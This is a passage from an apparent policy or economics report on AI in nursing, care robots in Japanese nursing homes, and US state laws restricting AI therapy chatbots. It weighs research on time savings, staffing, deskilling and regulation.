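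The hospital has a strong reason to notice if denials rise. Suppose each of the twelve posts costs $180,000 a year with benefits, or $2.16 million for all twelve, and each unpaid stay costs Montefiore $20,000. About 108 extra unpaid stays a year, or two a week, would cancel the saving even if Datavant worked for free. The hospital has less reason to notice when an insurer refuses an operation in advance, because it can give the slot to another patient. A contract with Datavant can specify how quickly files go out, but it can't specify how hard anyone argues for a difficult patient, which makes that effort a non-contractible quality.

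If managers are doing part of the old work, as the second grievance alleges, that part has not gone to software, and the saving is also smaller than it appears from the payroll. This would fit Mathew's account. Managers told her that "someone" would click on the relevant parts of a chart to send them to the insurer, and she could not tell whether that meant a nurse or a machine.

The nurses also object to giving Datavant access to medical records. TechSpot reports that the company's settlement over a 2024 data breach was $900,000. The Bronx Times reports $900 million, which is almost certainly an error.

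### Scheduling, monitoring and charting

Hospitals are also introducing AI into work much closer to patients. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) lists the AI tools that a nurse may encounter in a day. Wells and Park wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They built the list from focus groups with nurses and from industry and news sources, then refined it in a workshop. The report opens with a night shift worked by "Susan", a fictional nurse based on several nurses' experiences, who encounters at least eight kinds of AI.

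This method is good for finding problems that a vendor's tests would miss, such as a scheduling system that nobody on staff has the power to override. It can't establish how common those problems are or whether patients fare worse. Wells and Park say there is little evidence on how hospitals use these tools, who bears the risks and how much money the tools save.

They examine three products in depth:

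- Timpani, which schedules nurses' shifts. Nurses at several hospitals of the HCA chain say that it ignores their shift preferences, and they have raised concerns about staffing (Twenter (2026), in *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool*).
- Oxevision, which monitors patients in their rooms with a camera.
- The charting tools of Epic, a company that supplies many American hospitals with their electronic records.

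Scheduling software can change how much care patients get without taking over any nursing task. Jacobin reports that some managers use AI to schedule shifts without an overlap, and pass information between nurses electronically. An overlap means paying two nurses at once, but it also gives the outgoing nurse time to mention that a patient seems less alert than yesterday or that his daughter is worried. In a 2024 survey by the union National Nurses United, 12% of respondents said AI was part of their shift handovers, and 48% of those said its assessments didn't match their own. The survey doesn't establish who was right, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

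Wilkins (2026) reports in *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI* that Mercy Health-Springfield, a hospital in Ohio, is replacing dozens of technicians who watch patients' heart rhythms on screens and call the nurse in an emergency. New technology will send the data directly to carers. The hospital says this brings critical information closer to the bedside, and alerts could arrive sooner if they don't have to go through a technician.

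The technicians' work could pass to nurses. A technician can see that a patient has only knocked a sensor loose and avoid calling the nurse. If the software is worse at this, nurses will have to check more false alarms, and the hospital will have cut technicians' hours partly by using more of nurses' time. In *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California, says existing alerts produce so many false alarms that it is hard to know which to believe. Mercy's payroll would show the saving on technicians' wages but not the interruptions to nurses' work.

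### The dispute over a nurse shortage

Hospitals and vendors often justify these tools by citing a shortage of nurses. Wells and Park call the shortage a myth, pointing out that health care leads job growth in the United States. But there can be a shortage even while jobs grow, if demand grows faster.

A figure from the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, is more useful to the sceptics. It reports that about 5.6 million people hold a registered nursing licence, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only about 3.4 million registered nursing jobs. Some licence holders have retired or are close to it, so the gap overstates how many could return, but it suggests a considerable reserve. More than 100,000 nurses left the workforce during the pandemic, and some might come back for better pay or lighter workloads.

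In 2024 the federal Health Resources and Services Administration projected that the United States would have 6% fewer registered nurses than it needs in 2037, and 13% fewer outside metropolitan areas. The agency estimates need by assuming that present patterns of care continue, so its estimate is too low if hospitals are understaffed today.

Both sides can be right, because they mean different things by a shortage. Hospitals can't fill enough posts at the pay and workloads they offer, while many trained nurses would work under better conditions. Better pay would bring some of them back but make care more expensive, as the cost disease predicts. If a hospital can't afford that, or is in a rural area with few nurses, software that saves nurses time may be its only way to get more nursing hours. This argument for software is weaker at Montefiore, which eliminated the posts of twelve experienced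 nurses a few months after its staff picketed over an understaffed emergency room.

### What AI note-taking saves

The best evidence on freeing clinicians' time comes from studies of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In most of these studies, the scribes were used by doctors. In the largest randomised trial, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 doctors to use one of two scribes, DAX or Nabla, or to work as usual. In another randomised trial, Afshar and colleagues gave a scribe to 66 practitioners in groups, which started at different times in random order.

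| Study | Design | Time saved | Effect on strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, 238 doctors | Randomised trial | 9.5% of note time with Nabla, no clear saving with DAX | Task load 32 to 40 points lower on a 400-point scale |
| Afshar and colleagues, 66 practitioners | Randomised trial | About 22 minutes a day | Exhaustion 0.44 points lower on a five-point scale |
| Five institutions, 8,581 clinicians | Cohort, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe | 16 minutes of documentation per 8 hours of appointments | – |
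| One health system, 99 clinicians | Matched cohort | About 46 seconds per patient | Record-keeping after hours increased |
| Six health systems, 263 clinicians | Before and after, no comparison group | Less time on notes after hours | Burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days |

*The figures come from *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* and *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*.*

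The scribes seem to relieve doctors more reliably than they save time. A 9.5% saving on a five-minute note is about half a minute. DAX lowered doctors' sense of effort without clearly saving them time, which makes sense if correcting a draft is less tiring than writing one. But doctors in these trials knew whether they had a scribe, so their hopes for it may have affected their answers.

Clinicians are also poor judges of the time they save. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* describes a study of 252 doctors in which 86.5% thought they spent less time on notes, but those who thought so had not saved measurably more time than the others. A hospital that set its staffing by such a survey might rely on time savings that don't exist. The UCLA doctors also found occasional clinically significant errors, and somebody has to read every note to catch them.

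Some of the freed time goes to more appointments. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that clinicians in the five-institution study spent 13.4 fewer minutes on electronic records for every eight hours of appointments and saw 0.49 more patients a week. A doctor with four such days a week would save about 54 minutes. If an appointment takes half an hour, the extra patients would use about 15 of those minutes. The study doesn't show whether the remaining time went to patients, other tasks or rest.

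Doctors who use AI scribes may not go home earlier. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* found that the scribes saved 2.4 minutes per appointment, but found no reduction in after-hours record-keeping. In the study of 263 clinicians, participants reported paying more attention to their patients, but there was no comparison group, so some of that may reflect enthusiasm for a new tool.

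Managers can also decide how the saved time is used. The University of California, San Francisco, health system offered AI scribes to 2,018 doctors without requiring them to see more patients, according to *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*. Another employer could add two appointments to each doctor's day, which could take more time than the scribe had saved. That would probably undo the reduction in exhaustion, which might otherwise help to keep staff.

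The results may not carry over to nurses, whose records are different. A doctor's note mostly summarises one conversation, but a nurse records measurements, medicines and observations throughout a shift and says few of them aloud. *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation*, a before-and-after study in German long-term care, describes the evidence for nurses as more limited and mixed. Some tests found savings, including one of up to 6.1 minutes per documentation task when nurses dictated instead of typing, but many found no significant effect. In one hospital, nurses who could use a mobile device at the bedside spent less time on records and more with patients. Language models can also draft handover notes from existing records, as *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes at three hospitals in Taiwan. This seems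 to suit nursing better than software that relies on conversations.

### If hospitals take the savings as fewer nurses

Large studies link nurses' workloads to patients' deaths. *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (Aiken et al., 2002) covered 232,342 surgical patients in 168 Pennsylvania hospitals. Each extra patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of a patient dying within 30 days, after adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals, and with 23% higher odds of burnout among nurses. *Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries* (Aiken et al., 2014), which covered 422,730 patients, found almost the same increase in mortality.

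These studies compare hospitals at one point in time, so part of the difference could come from other advantages of well-staffed hospitals. A law in Queensland, Australia, provides better evidence of cause. In 2016 it limited the average number of patients per nurse in some public hospitals. McHugh and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation*, compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 others before and after the change. Having one fewer patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death. They estimated that fewer readmissions and shorter stays saved about twice as much as the extra nurses cost.

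If a hospital treats 10,000 surgical patients a year, 2% of whom die within 30 days, and raises each nurse's load from five patients to six, about 14 more patients die, assuming the 7% increase in deaths is causal. Each patient gets 4 hours of nursing a day instead of 4.8, so over a five-day stay the hospital saves 4 hours per patient, or 40,000 hours a year. It saves about 2,900 hours for each extra death, which is about 1.6 years of a nurse's work. At $80 an hour, that is about $230,000 per death. American government agencies value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so cutting nurses would be a very bad trade even if these patients had far fewer years left than average.

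A documentation tool saves far less time than that cut removes. Suppose a ward has 30 patients and six nurses on a 12-hour shift, and a tool saves each nurse 22 minutes, as in the trial by Afshar and colleagues. Together they save 2.2 hours. If the manager removes one nurse because of this, the ward loses 12 hours of nursing time and the other five nurses have six patients each. The tool would have to save each nurse two hours a shift before five could do the work of six, and the ward would still have one fewer person to notice a patient getting worse.

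Nurses save lives partly by spotting early signs of deterioration, so software that spotted them reliably could reduce the added risk of death when a nurse takes on a sixth patient. Aiken and colleagues' data come from hospitals without such software. But a hospital should see deaths fall at the same staffing level before it cuts nurses on that basis.

### Losing the skill to check the software

Clinicians who work with AI may get worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

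The centres in this observational study didn't choose at random which patients would have AI, so different patients or busier clinics could explain some of the fall. In randomised trials, such software generally raises detection while it is on. A hospital could therefore detect more overall but less than before whenever the system failed or a patient was examined without it.

Clinicians may also follow software when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that they believed came from AI. Inexperienced readers got about 80% of the scans right when the rating was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience gave partial protection, but beginners will not gain that experience if software takes the cases they learn on.

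Joe-Ann Fergus, who directs the Massachusetts Nurses Association, told Prism that the earlier new clinicians are exposed to AI, the higher their risk of losing skills. She gave no data. The Polish and mammography studies tested doctors reading images, so their findings should apply best to similar nursing tasks, such as reading a heart monitor, where a person repeatedly looks for the same pattern as the software. The findings apply less well to comforting a frightened patient or recognizing from several small signs that someone is getting worse.

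Note-taking is somewhere in between. A nurse writing a handover has to decide what matters about each patient, but can skip that step when approving a draft. A hospital could test whether this makes nurses worse at assessing patients by having them assess some patients before seeing the software's summary or risk score, then comparing what they catch from year to year.

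## Care robots in Japanese nursing homes

Montefiore eliminated posts held by experienced nurses, whereas Japanese nursing homes mostly can't find enough staff. Japan's regional governments have helped these homes pay for robots since 2015, which makes Japan a good place to study how machines affect care work when workers are scarce. Most of these robots are simpler than the word suggests. The most common kind is a sensor that alerts staff when a resident has got out of bed.

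### Fixed prices and empty posts

In 2024, 29.3% of people in Japan were 65 or older. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) cites official estimates that the country will be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040. Care employers already have about twice as many openings per applicant as employers in general. The work is hard on the body and poorly paid. In 2017, hourly care workers earned an average of 965 yen (about $9.65) an hour, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen. Of those who left the job, 14.3% gave back pain as a reason.

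Public insurance has covered long-term care in Japan since 2000, and the government sets the same prices for every home. In the two-sector model, care becomes more expensive as wages rise elsewhere. Japanese homes can't raise their prices, so the same pressure tends to leave jobs unfilled. They also can't easily earn more by admitting more residents, because homes that provide permanent care are about 97% full. The law requires at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents.

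Some of Japan's 47 prefectures (regional governments) began subsidising care robots in 2015, and by 2019 all but four had a subsidy. They typically paid half the price, up to 100,000 yen per robot. With the subsidy, a 200,000-yen robot cost a nursing home the same as 104 hours of a care worker's time. If the robot saved 20 minutes of work a day, the home would recover that cost in about ten months, but only if the manager reduced paid hours by the same amount. Otherwise, staff would have more time for other work, but the home would save no money.

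### What the robots do

Japan's industry ministry calls a machine a robot if it senses information, makes decisions based on it and takes physical action in response. In a national survey in 2017, 26% of nursing homes had at least one:

| Type | What it does | Homes that had one |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Uses a bed pad or camera to alert staff when a resident gets up or falls | 14.9% |
| Transfer aid | Helps a carer lift a resident, for example from bed to wheelchair | 7.7% |
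| Mobility aid | Helps a resident move about, bathe or use the toilet | 5.3% |
| Communication | Offers residents comfort and interaction | 2.8% |

Few of these machines needed much of what people now call AI. A bed pad can raise an alarm using a fixed rule, and a wearable transfer aid supports the carer, who still does the lifting. Monitoring is the main exception. According to the University of Notre Dame's Kellogg Institute, some monitoring systems use computer vision, software that interprets camera images. Few homes used robots for intimate work; 2.9% had bathing aids and 0.5% had toileting aids.

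### Using subsidies to isolate the effect of robots

In 2017, nursing homes with robots had 48 care workers on average, and those without had 40. The robots may not explain the difference, because the homes with robots also had more residents with severe needs and were more likely to employ a human resources manager. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021) tried to isolate the effect of the robots with an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether a home has robots but affects its staffing in no other way. Their variable was the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise, divided by the number of nursing homes there.

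The method divides one difference between prefectures by another:

$$\text{effect of having a robot} = \frac{\text{difference in staffing}}{\text{difference in the share of homes with robots}}$$

For example, if one prefecture plans to subsidise half a robot more per nursing home than another, it is estimated to have a 21 percentage point higher share of homes with robots and about 6% more care workers per home than comparable homes in the other. If robots are the only reason for the extra workers, having them increases a home's number of care workers by about 28% (6% divided by 0.21).

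The division also magnifies errors. If homes in the generous prefecture had 3% more care workers for some unrelated reason, that would account for half of the estimated effect. The key assumption is therefore that the subsidy plans are connected with staffing only through robots.

One reason to doubt this is that municipalities ask local homes how many robots they intend to buy before drawing up a plan. A region where many homes are expanding could therefore plan more robots and also hire more people. In defence of the method, Eggleston and colleagues found no characteristic of prefectures, such as unemployment or the number of elderly people, that clearly predicted which ones offered subsidies. But they tested about 20 characteristics on only 47 prefectures, so they could easily have missed one that mattered.

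Having a robot raised a nursing home's number of care workers by an estimated 28% and its number of nurses by an estimated 39%. All of the increase was in non-regular staff, who have temporary or flexible contracts with fewer benefits and often work part-time. The number of regular staff did not clearly change. Homes with robots were also 26 percentage points less likely to call retention a problem, though the confidence interval runs from 2 to 50 points. Turnover did not change significantly.

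The 28% increase in staff is surprisingly large. It means about 12 more care workers in the average home, and homes on fixed prices have no obvious way to pay for them. Eggleston and colleagues also found that wages fell by 7.7 percentage points as a share of revenue, while revenue growth did not clearly change. These results are consistent only if the extra staff worked short hours or took over hours that others had worked. The survey did not record hours, so the amount of care per resident could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

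*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, an updated working paper from May 2026 by Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, gives the same staffing estimates and shows how they depend on the statistical controls. With no controls, the estimate for care workers is negative but very imprecise. It is still slightly below zero after controls for prefecture and basic features such as the type of home and its location. It becomes clearly positive only when the comparison is between homes with similar numbers of residents at each level of need. This comparison is sensible because larger homes and frailer residents require more staff, but the estimate changes so much with the controls that it deserves less confidence than its narrow margin of error suggests.

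The team also could not repeat the result for other years. The method would not work for 2016 because too few prefectures offered subsidies, and by 2018 so many did that the differences between them were too small.

### Lower pay for nurses

The 2021 paper also found that robots reduced regular nurses' monthly pay by about 22%, or roughly 76,000 yen. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that monitoring sensors replaced some night-time rounds, so nurses worked fewer night shifts. Some nurses would accept lower pay for more nights at home, but others could not afford it. Without data on hours, nobody can tell whether nurses were paid less for the same work.

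The abstract of the May 2026 version no longer mentions nurses' pay, but an appendix still shows a fall of about 24%. This result also depends on the instrumental variable, because a simple comparison shows almost the same pay in homes with and without robots. Care workers' pay did not clearly fall, perhaps because it was already close to the legal minimum.

Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, an article from the Stanford centre where Eggleston works, claims more about care quality than the data support. The 2017 survey did not measure outcomes for residents. Homes with robots had more nurses per resident and fewer retention problems, and the researchers inferred from this that quality might have improved.

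### Homes surveyed in 2020 and 2022

For *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) surveyed nursing homes in early 2020 and again in 2022, asking which robots each home used, what tasks the robots did and how residents fared. Their results are associations, because they did not use the subsidies to isolate the robots' effect. They adjusted for differences between homes such as size and management practices, but homes that managed the pandemic well may also have bought more robots.

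The staffing increase was much smaller than in the subsidy study. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a think tank, the researchers report that homes had an average of 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020. Doubling that number was associated with 3% more caregivers, or about 1.2 people. The subsidy study estimated the effect of having any robots rather than more of them, but an increase of one or two people is still easier to believe than an increase of twelve. Fewer employees quit as homes added robots.

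ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), a note from another think tank, gives figures from the working paper:

| Outcome | Change associated with robots |
|---|---|
| Pressure ulcers | 26% fewer |
| Falls at night | 7% fewer |
| Productivity | 2% higher |
| Full-time care workers | 3% fewer |

Pressure ulcers are wounds that develop when someone lies in one position for too long. A sensor that tracks movement in bed could help prevent them by showing staff who needs turning. Homes with more robots, especially monitoring robots, also restrained residents less. If staff know at once when an unsteady resident gets up, they have less reason to restrain that resident. Both explanations are plausible, and a reduction in ulcers of close to 26% would matter far more to residents than a small change in staffing.

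However, homes with mobility robots reported more falls. The researchers suggest that vulnerable residents get into difficulty when they use new technology to move about more. Alternatively, homes may buy these robots because their residents are already unsteady. Even if the robots do cause falls, some residents may accept that risk to be able to walk to the dining room, and a count of falls does not measure that benefit.

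The 2% productivity gain in nursing homes is small compared with the cost disease. If productivity elsewhere grows by 2% a year, a one-off gain of that size offsets about one year's rise in the relative cost of care. Homes would need a similar gain every year to stop that cost from rising.

The effect on the workforce is mixed. Lower quit rates help homes keep skilled carers, but the Kellogg Institute reports that robot use was associated with more demand for part-time and less experienced staff and less for experienced staff. Many part-timers prefer their contracts; in the 2017 survey, more than 60% of non-regular carers in permanent-care homes did not want to become regular employees. But a home that uses sensors to manage with fewer experienced carers may find it harder to train new staff.

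### What Wright saw in one nursing home

The anthropologist James Wright reached a much less favourable conclusion in his book *Robots Won't Save Japan*. He observed a publicly funded nursing home as it tried out three robots: Hug, which helps lift residents; Paro, a robotic seal that responds to touch and sound; and Pepper, a small humanoid that helped with recreation. The home's director decided that none of them saved enough work.

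Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes the observation that "the care robots themselves required care". Staff had to move, clean and start them, explain them repeatedly to residents, watch them during use and put them away afterwards. According to Hundt's (2024) review of the book *Robots Won't Save Japan*, titled *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, the robots also undermined the most meaningful moments of the job, and homes eventually returned them. If the robot Pepper leads the singing, a carer may spend the session supervising it instead of singing with the residents.

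A machine that helps carers lift residents can be useful and still add work. A resident who can't stand may need lifting eight times a day. If a home has 30 such residents and the machine adds two minutes to each lift, the home needs eight more hours of work a day, equal to a full shift. In a government pilot in 40 homes, carers said that free-standing transfer aids took time to use, but also that they were safer. A machine like this may be worth having because it protects carers' backs, even though it doesn't save staff time.

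Wright's method is good for finding work that a questionnaire would miss, but it can't establish how common the problem is, because one home and three robots may not be typical. AAGE's *Relatives and Robots*, a conversation between Wright and the anthropologist Jason Danely, describes evidence on the real-world use of care robots as "still patchy".

### Why the surveys and the ethnography disagree

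The type of robot probably explains much of the disagreement. Monitoring robots account for most of the favourable results in the surveys, and none of Wright's three robots was one. A bed sensor stays in place and residents don't have to learn how to use it, while Pepper needs an audience and someone to look after it. In a government survey, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms.

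If a home tries a robot and sends it back, a later survey will probably count it as a home without robots. The surveys therefore mostly compare homes that found robots useful enough to keep with all other homes, including some where robots failed. The homes that kept robots could show real benefits even if half of all purchases were a waste of money.

A third reason is that the surveys count staff, while Wright watched their work. A home may have more staff because robots made the job attractive enough for people to stay, or because robots created work that took more people to do. The lower quit rate favours the first explanation, but both can be true of different robots in the same home. To find out, researchers would have to time the work on each shift, including time spent looking after the machines.

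Wright observed trials, when staff were still learning to use the robots, so some of the extra work might have faded with practice. Staff would still need to clean the robots and explain them again to residents with dementia who forget them from one day to the next.

### Why few carers lost their jobs

The minimum staffing rule probably explains little of this. The average permanent-care home in the 2017 survey had 62 residents and employed about 49 care workers and nurses, while the law required about 21. Some of them worked part-time or in the home's other services, so the real margin was narrower, but Eggleston and colleagues conclude that the rule was "not binding on average". The rule still protects residents in the most thinly staffed homes, and it would matter more if robots became good enough that managers were tempted to cut staff deeply.

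Unfilled posts matter more. If a home is three carers short and buys sensors that do the work of half a carer, it is still two and a half carers short. Nobody loses a job, though the home may stop advertising one of the vacancies. Vogt and Koenig describe care facilities that respond to the shortage by both using robots and recruiting migrants, women and older workers. In 2017, 21% of homes with robots employed foreign workers, compared with 14% of homes without robots.

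Most of the work also still has to be done by hand. A sensor can detect that a resident has fallen, but someone has to be nearby to help her up. If the 49 staff work an average of 30 hours a week, only about nine are on duty at any moment to wash, feed, dress and reassure 62 people. Removing one would noticeably increase the others' work, even if a sensor had saved everyone a few trips down the corridor. In practice, these robots therefore mostly augmented carers' work.

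The result could be different in a country where nursing homes have few unfilled jobs or where owners can keep the savings. All the Japanese homes in the 2017 study were non-profits. A for-profit chain with the same sensors and plenty of job applicants would have a stronger reason to cut its night staff.

### Newer robots with more AI

More capable AI could weaken the last of these limits, because a robot that could safely wash or dress a resident would replace hours of work that a bed sensor cannot. In the published 2026 version of their study, Eggleston and colleagues describe a shift since the late 2010s towards AI safety monitoring, support for people with dementia and software that organises carers' work. But their data stop in 2017, and the more recent surveys they cite cover 2020 to 2022. The favourable results therefore come mainly from sensors and simple aids in everyday use, and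 provide little evidence about whether a robot that performs well in a demonstration would save time on an ordinary night shift.

Japan could cheaply test the effects of care robots by running a randomised trial through its subsidies. Prefectures usually subsidise a limited number of robots and give the money to the first homes that apply. If they drew lots among the applicants instead, they could compare the homes that won the draw with those that lost on hours worked, nurses' pay, pressure ulcers and falls, and check after a year which robots the homes still used.

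## Laws that reserve therapy for people

Several American states have made it illegal to offer software in place of a psychotherapist, whereas Japan's governments pay nursing homes to try machines. These state laws stop managers from cutting therapists' hours and giving their patients a chatbot. They also apply where there was no therapist to replace, so they can prevent software from expanding access to care.

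### What Illinois forbids and allows

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect on 1 August 2025, bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly includes therapy through internet-based AI. The act defines therapy as any service to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health.

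Licensed professionals also may not let AI do any of these things:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication
- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states

Therapeutic communication includes reassurance and empathy. A clinic's chatbot could therefore remind a client of an appointment, but not comfort him if he replied that he was too anxious to come.

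Professionals may still use AI for scheduling, billing and routine messages, which the act calls administrative support. They may also use it for "supplementary support", such as writing therapy notes, analysing anonymised data on clients' progress and finding outside services. They keep full responsibility for the results. If they use AI for supplementary support and the session is recorded or transcribed, they must first tell the client in writing about the tool and its purpose, and get written consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

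An AI scribe is therefore lawful in Illinois with consent, but a company may not offer a programme like Therabot as therapy. The Stockholm arrangement, in which a psychologist approved every AI-written reply, is harder to classify. A professional may approve AI's recommendations, but supplementary support excludes anything involving therapeutic communication, which includes feedback to a client.

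The lawful uses save much less time than the forbidden ones. In the five-institution study of AI scribes, clinicians saved 16 minutes for every eight hours of appointments. If therapists saved as much and spent all of it with clients, they could provide about 3% more therapy. ieso's app, by contrast, needed about a quarter of the usual clinician time.

The state can fine a violator up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act does not define how to count violations, so an app with 1,000 users in Illinois might risk $10,000 if its offer counts as one violation or $10 million if each user counts separately, which is enough uncertainty to make a small company leave the state.

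### ChatGPT and the products that left

The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. The last exemption probably protects ChatGPT as long as its maker does not present it as a therapist. The act's wording leaves some doubt, because a chatbot that calms an anxious person arguably improves their mental health. But the rules on therapeutic communication bind licensed professionals, so they do not apply to someone typing to ChatGPT at home.

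Developers therefore have a strong reason to change their wording. Shastri (2025), in *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape of AI therapy apps*, reported for the Associated Press that Earkick had changed its chatbot's description from an AI counsellor to a chatbot for self care. People in Illinois who downloaded Ash, an AI therapy app, instead got a message blaming the law and urging them to email their legislators. Other companies were waiting for legal clarity before changing anything. These reactions are better documented than any fines. The act lets the state's licensing department investigate suspected violations, but does not require it to publish the results or find out what happened to people who lost a service.

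A state can also pursue false claims without banning AI therapy. Pennsylvania sued the role-playing site Character.AI in May 2026 over chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. Reporters then found that chatbots on five other sites gave them false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). Stopping such claims takes nothing useful away from patients.

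### Nevada, Utah and the laws of 2026

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) is clearer about general chatbots. Companies may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would count as professional care if a human provided it, and may not claim that their system can provide such care. ChatGPT probably passes this test because its maker built it for general use. Awkwardly, designing a chatbot more carefully for therapy, as the Dartmouth researchers did, makes it a clearer violation.

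Nevada's clinicians may use AI only for administrative tasks, and must check the accuracy of any session notes it organises. Public schools may not use it to do a counsellor's mental health work. The state must also publish advice on finding care and on using AI, which could help people who will use chatbots regardless of the law.

Utah permits these products and regulates how companies run them. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) apply to a generative chatbot if its supplier presents it as able to help with mental health, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can, so a supplier cannot avoid the law just by changing the label. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, when a user returns after seven days away, and whenever a user asks. Suppliers may not sell what users type or use it to target advertisements at them. Software that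 only delivers scripted exercises or matches people with a human therapist is exempt.

Utah also offers suppliers a legal defence if the state accuses them of unlicensed or unprofessional practice. To use it, they must have filed and followed a safety policy that involves licensed therapists in development and includes procedures for emergencies. They must also test that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional, which is a demanding standard when a user's alternative is no therapy at all. But the state does not have to approve the policy before the product goes on sale.

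| State | In force | Software as therapy | Clinicians' use of AI | Maximum fine per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Allowed, with disclosure and privacy rules | No new limits | $2,500 |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Banned if specifically programmed for it | Administrative tasks | $15,000 |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Banned unless a licensed professional conducts it | Administrative and supplementary tasks | $10,000 |
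| Tennessee | July 2026 | No claims that AI is, or can act as, a qualified professional | No new limits | $5,000 |

*The entry for Tennessee comes from Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a comparison on an app maker's website.*

More states followed in 2026. In June, Rhode Island adopted the structure of the Illinois act almost word for word, and Vermont passed its own version. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Colorado, Maine and Tennessee, although Moen reads Tennessee's law as a rule on advertising. Eleven states, some of which also have therapy laws, regulate companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or role play. The first of these laws, in New York and California, require companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services and tell users that they are talking to AI. For people who confide in a chatbot,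 such rules may matter more than a ban on products sold as therapy.

California came close to passing a stricter law. The bill would have required a licensed professional to approve any triage decision made by AI (GovBuddy, *SB 903*, 2026). Software could have scored a questionnaire and sent the result to a clinician, but it could not have used the score to decide how urgently a person needed care. The bill could have outlawed instant recommendations like those in Kaiser's E-Visit, though software that applies a fixed cut-off to a score might not have met the bill's definition of AI. Unlike Illinois's law, the bill would have let software talk to patients as a therapist does if federal regulators had cleared it for that use.

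Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. He objected that its restrictions, including the approval of routine screening decisions, were too broad, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). But he signed a law that bars AI from independently performing functions reserved to licensed clinicians.

### Permission in stages

Utah is also trying a gradual approach with a simpler medical task. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026. AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, from a short list of products applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions for the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample.

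A regulator could apply the same method to AI therapy, but would need more patients at each stage. The chance of seeing at least one serious error depends on how rare such errors are:

| Serious errors affect | Chance of one in 100 patients | In 500 | In 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 patient in 100 | 63% | 99% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 26% |

Five hundred patients may be enough for acne creams, where most mistakes are mild and visible, but they are too few for a chatbot that might mishandle one suicidal crisis in 1,000 patients. These figures also hold only if reviewers recognise every error. A physician can check a prescription in a minute or two, but a therapist would have to read hours of conversation, and the worst outcome might come after the conversation had ended.

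If each patient's transcripts took an hour to read, full review of 3,000 patients would take 3,000 hours, enough for 375 eight-hour courses of therapy. That is a lot of time for one clinic, but it comes to less than two minutes for each of 100,000 later users. Reviewers may also start to approve whatever the software produces, so a regulator should occasionally insert known errors to see whether they catch them. Still, staged permission produces evidence about the product as it goes, which a ban does not, and a regulator can stop it. The acts in Illinois and Nevada contain no exemption for clinical trials.

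### Protecting patients or protecting therapists

The economic case for reserving work assumes that patients cannot judge the quality of care. *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (Leland, 1979) describes a market in which buyers who cannot tell good practitioners from bad pay both the same. Good practitioners, who could earn more elsewhere, then leave, and average quality falls. A minimum standard can prevent this. Leland also warns that a profession that sets its own standard will tend to set it too high, because excluding applicants reduces competition.

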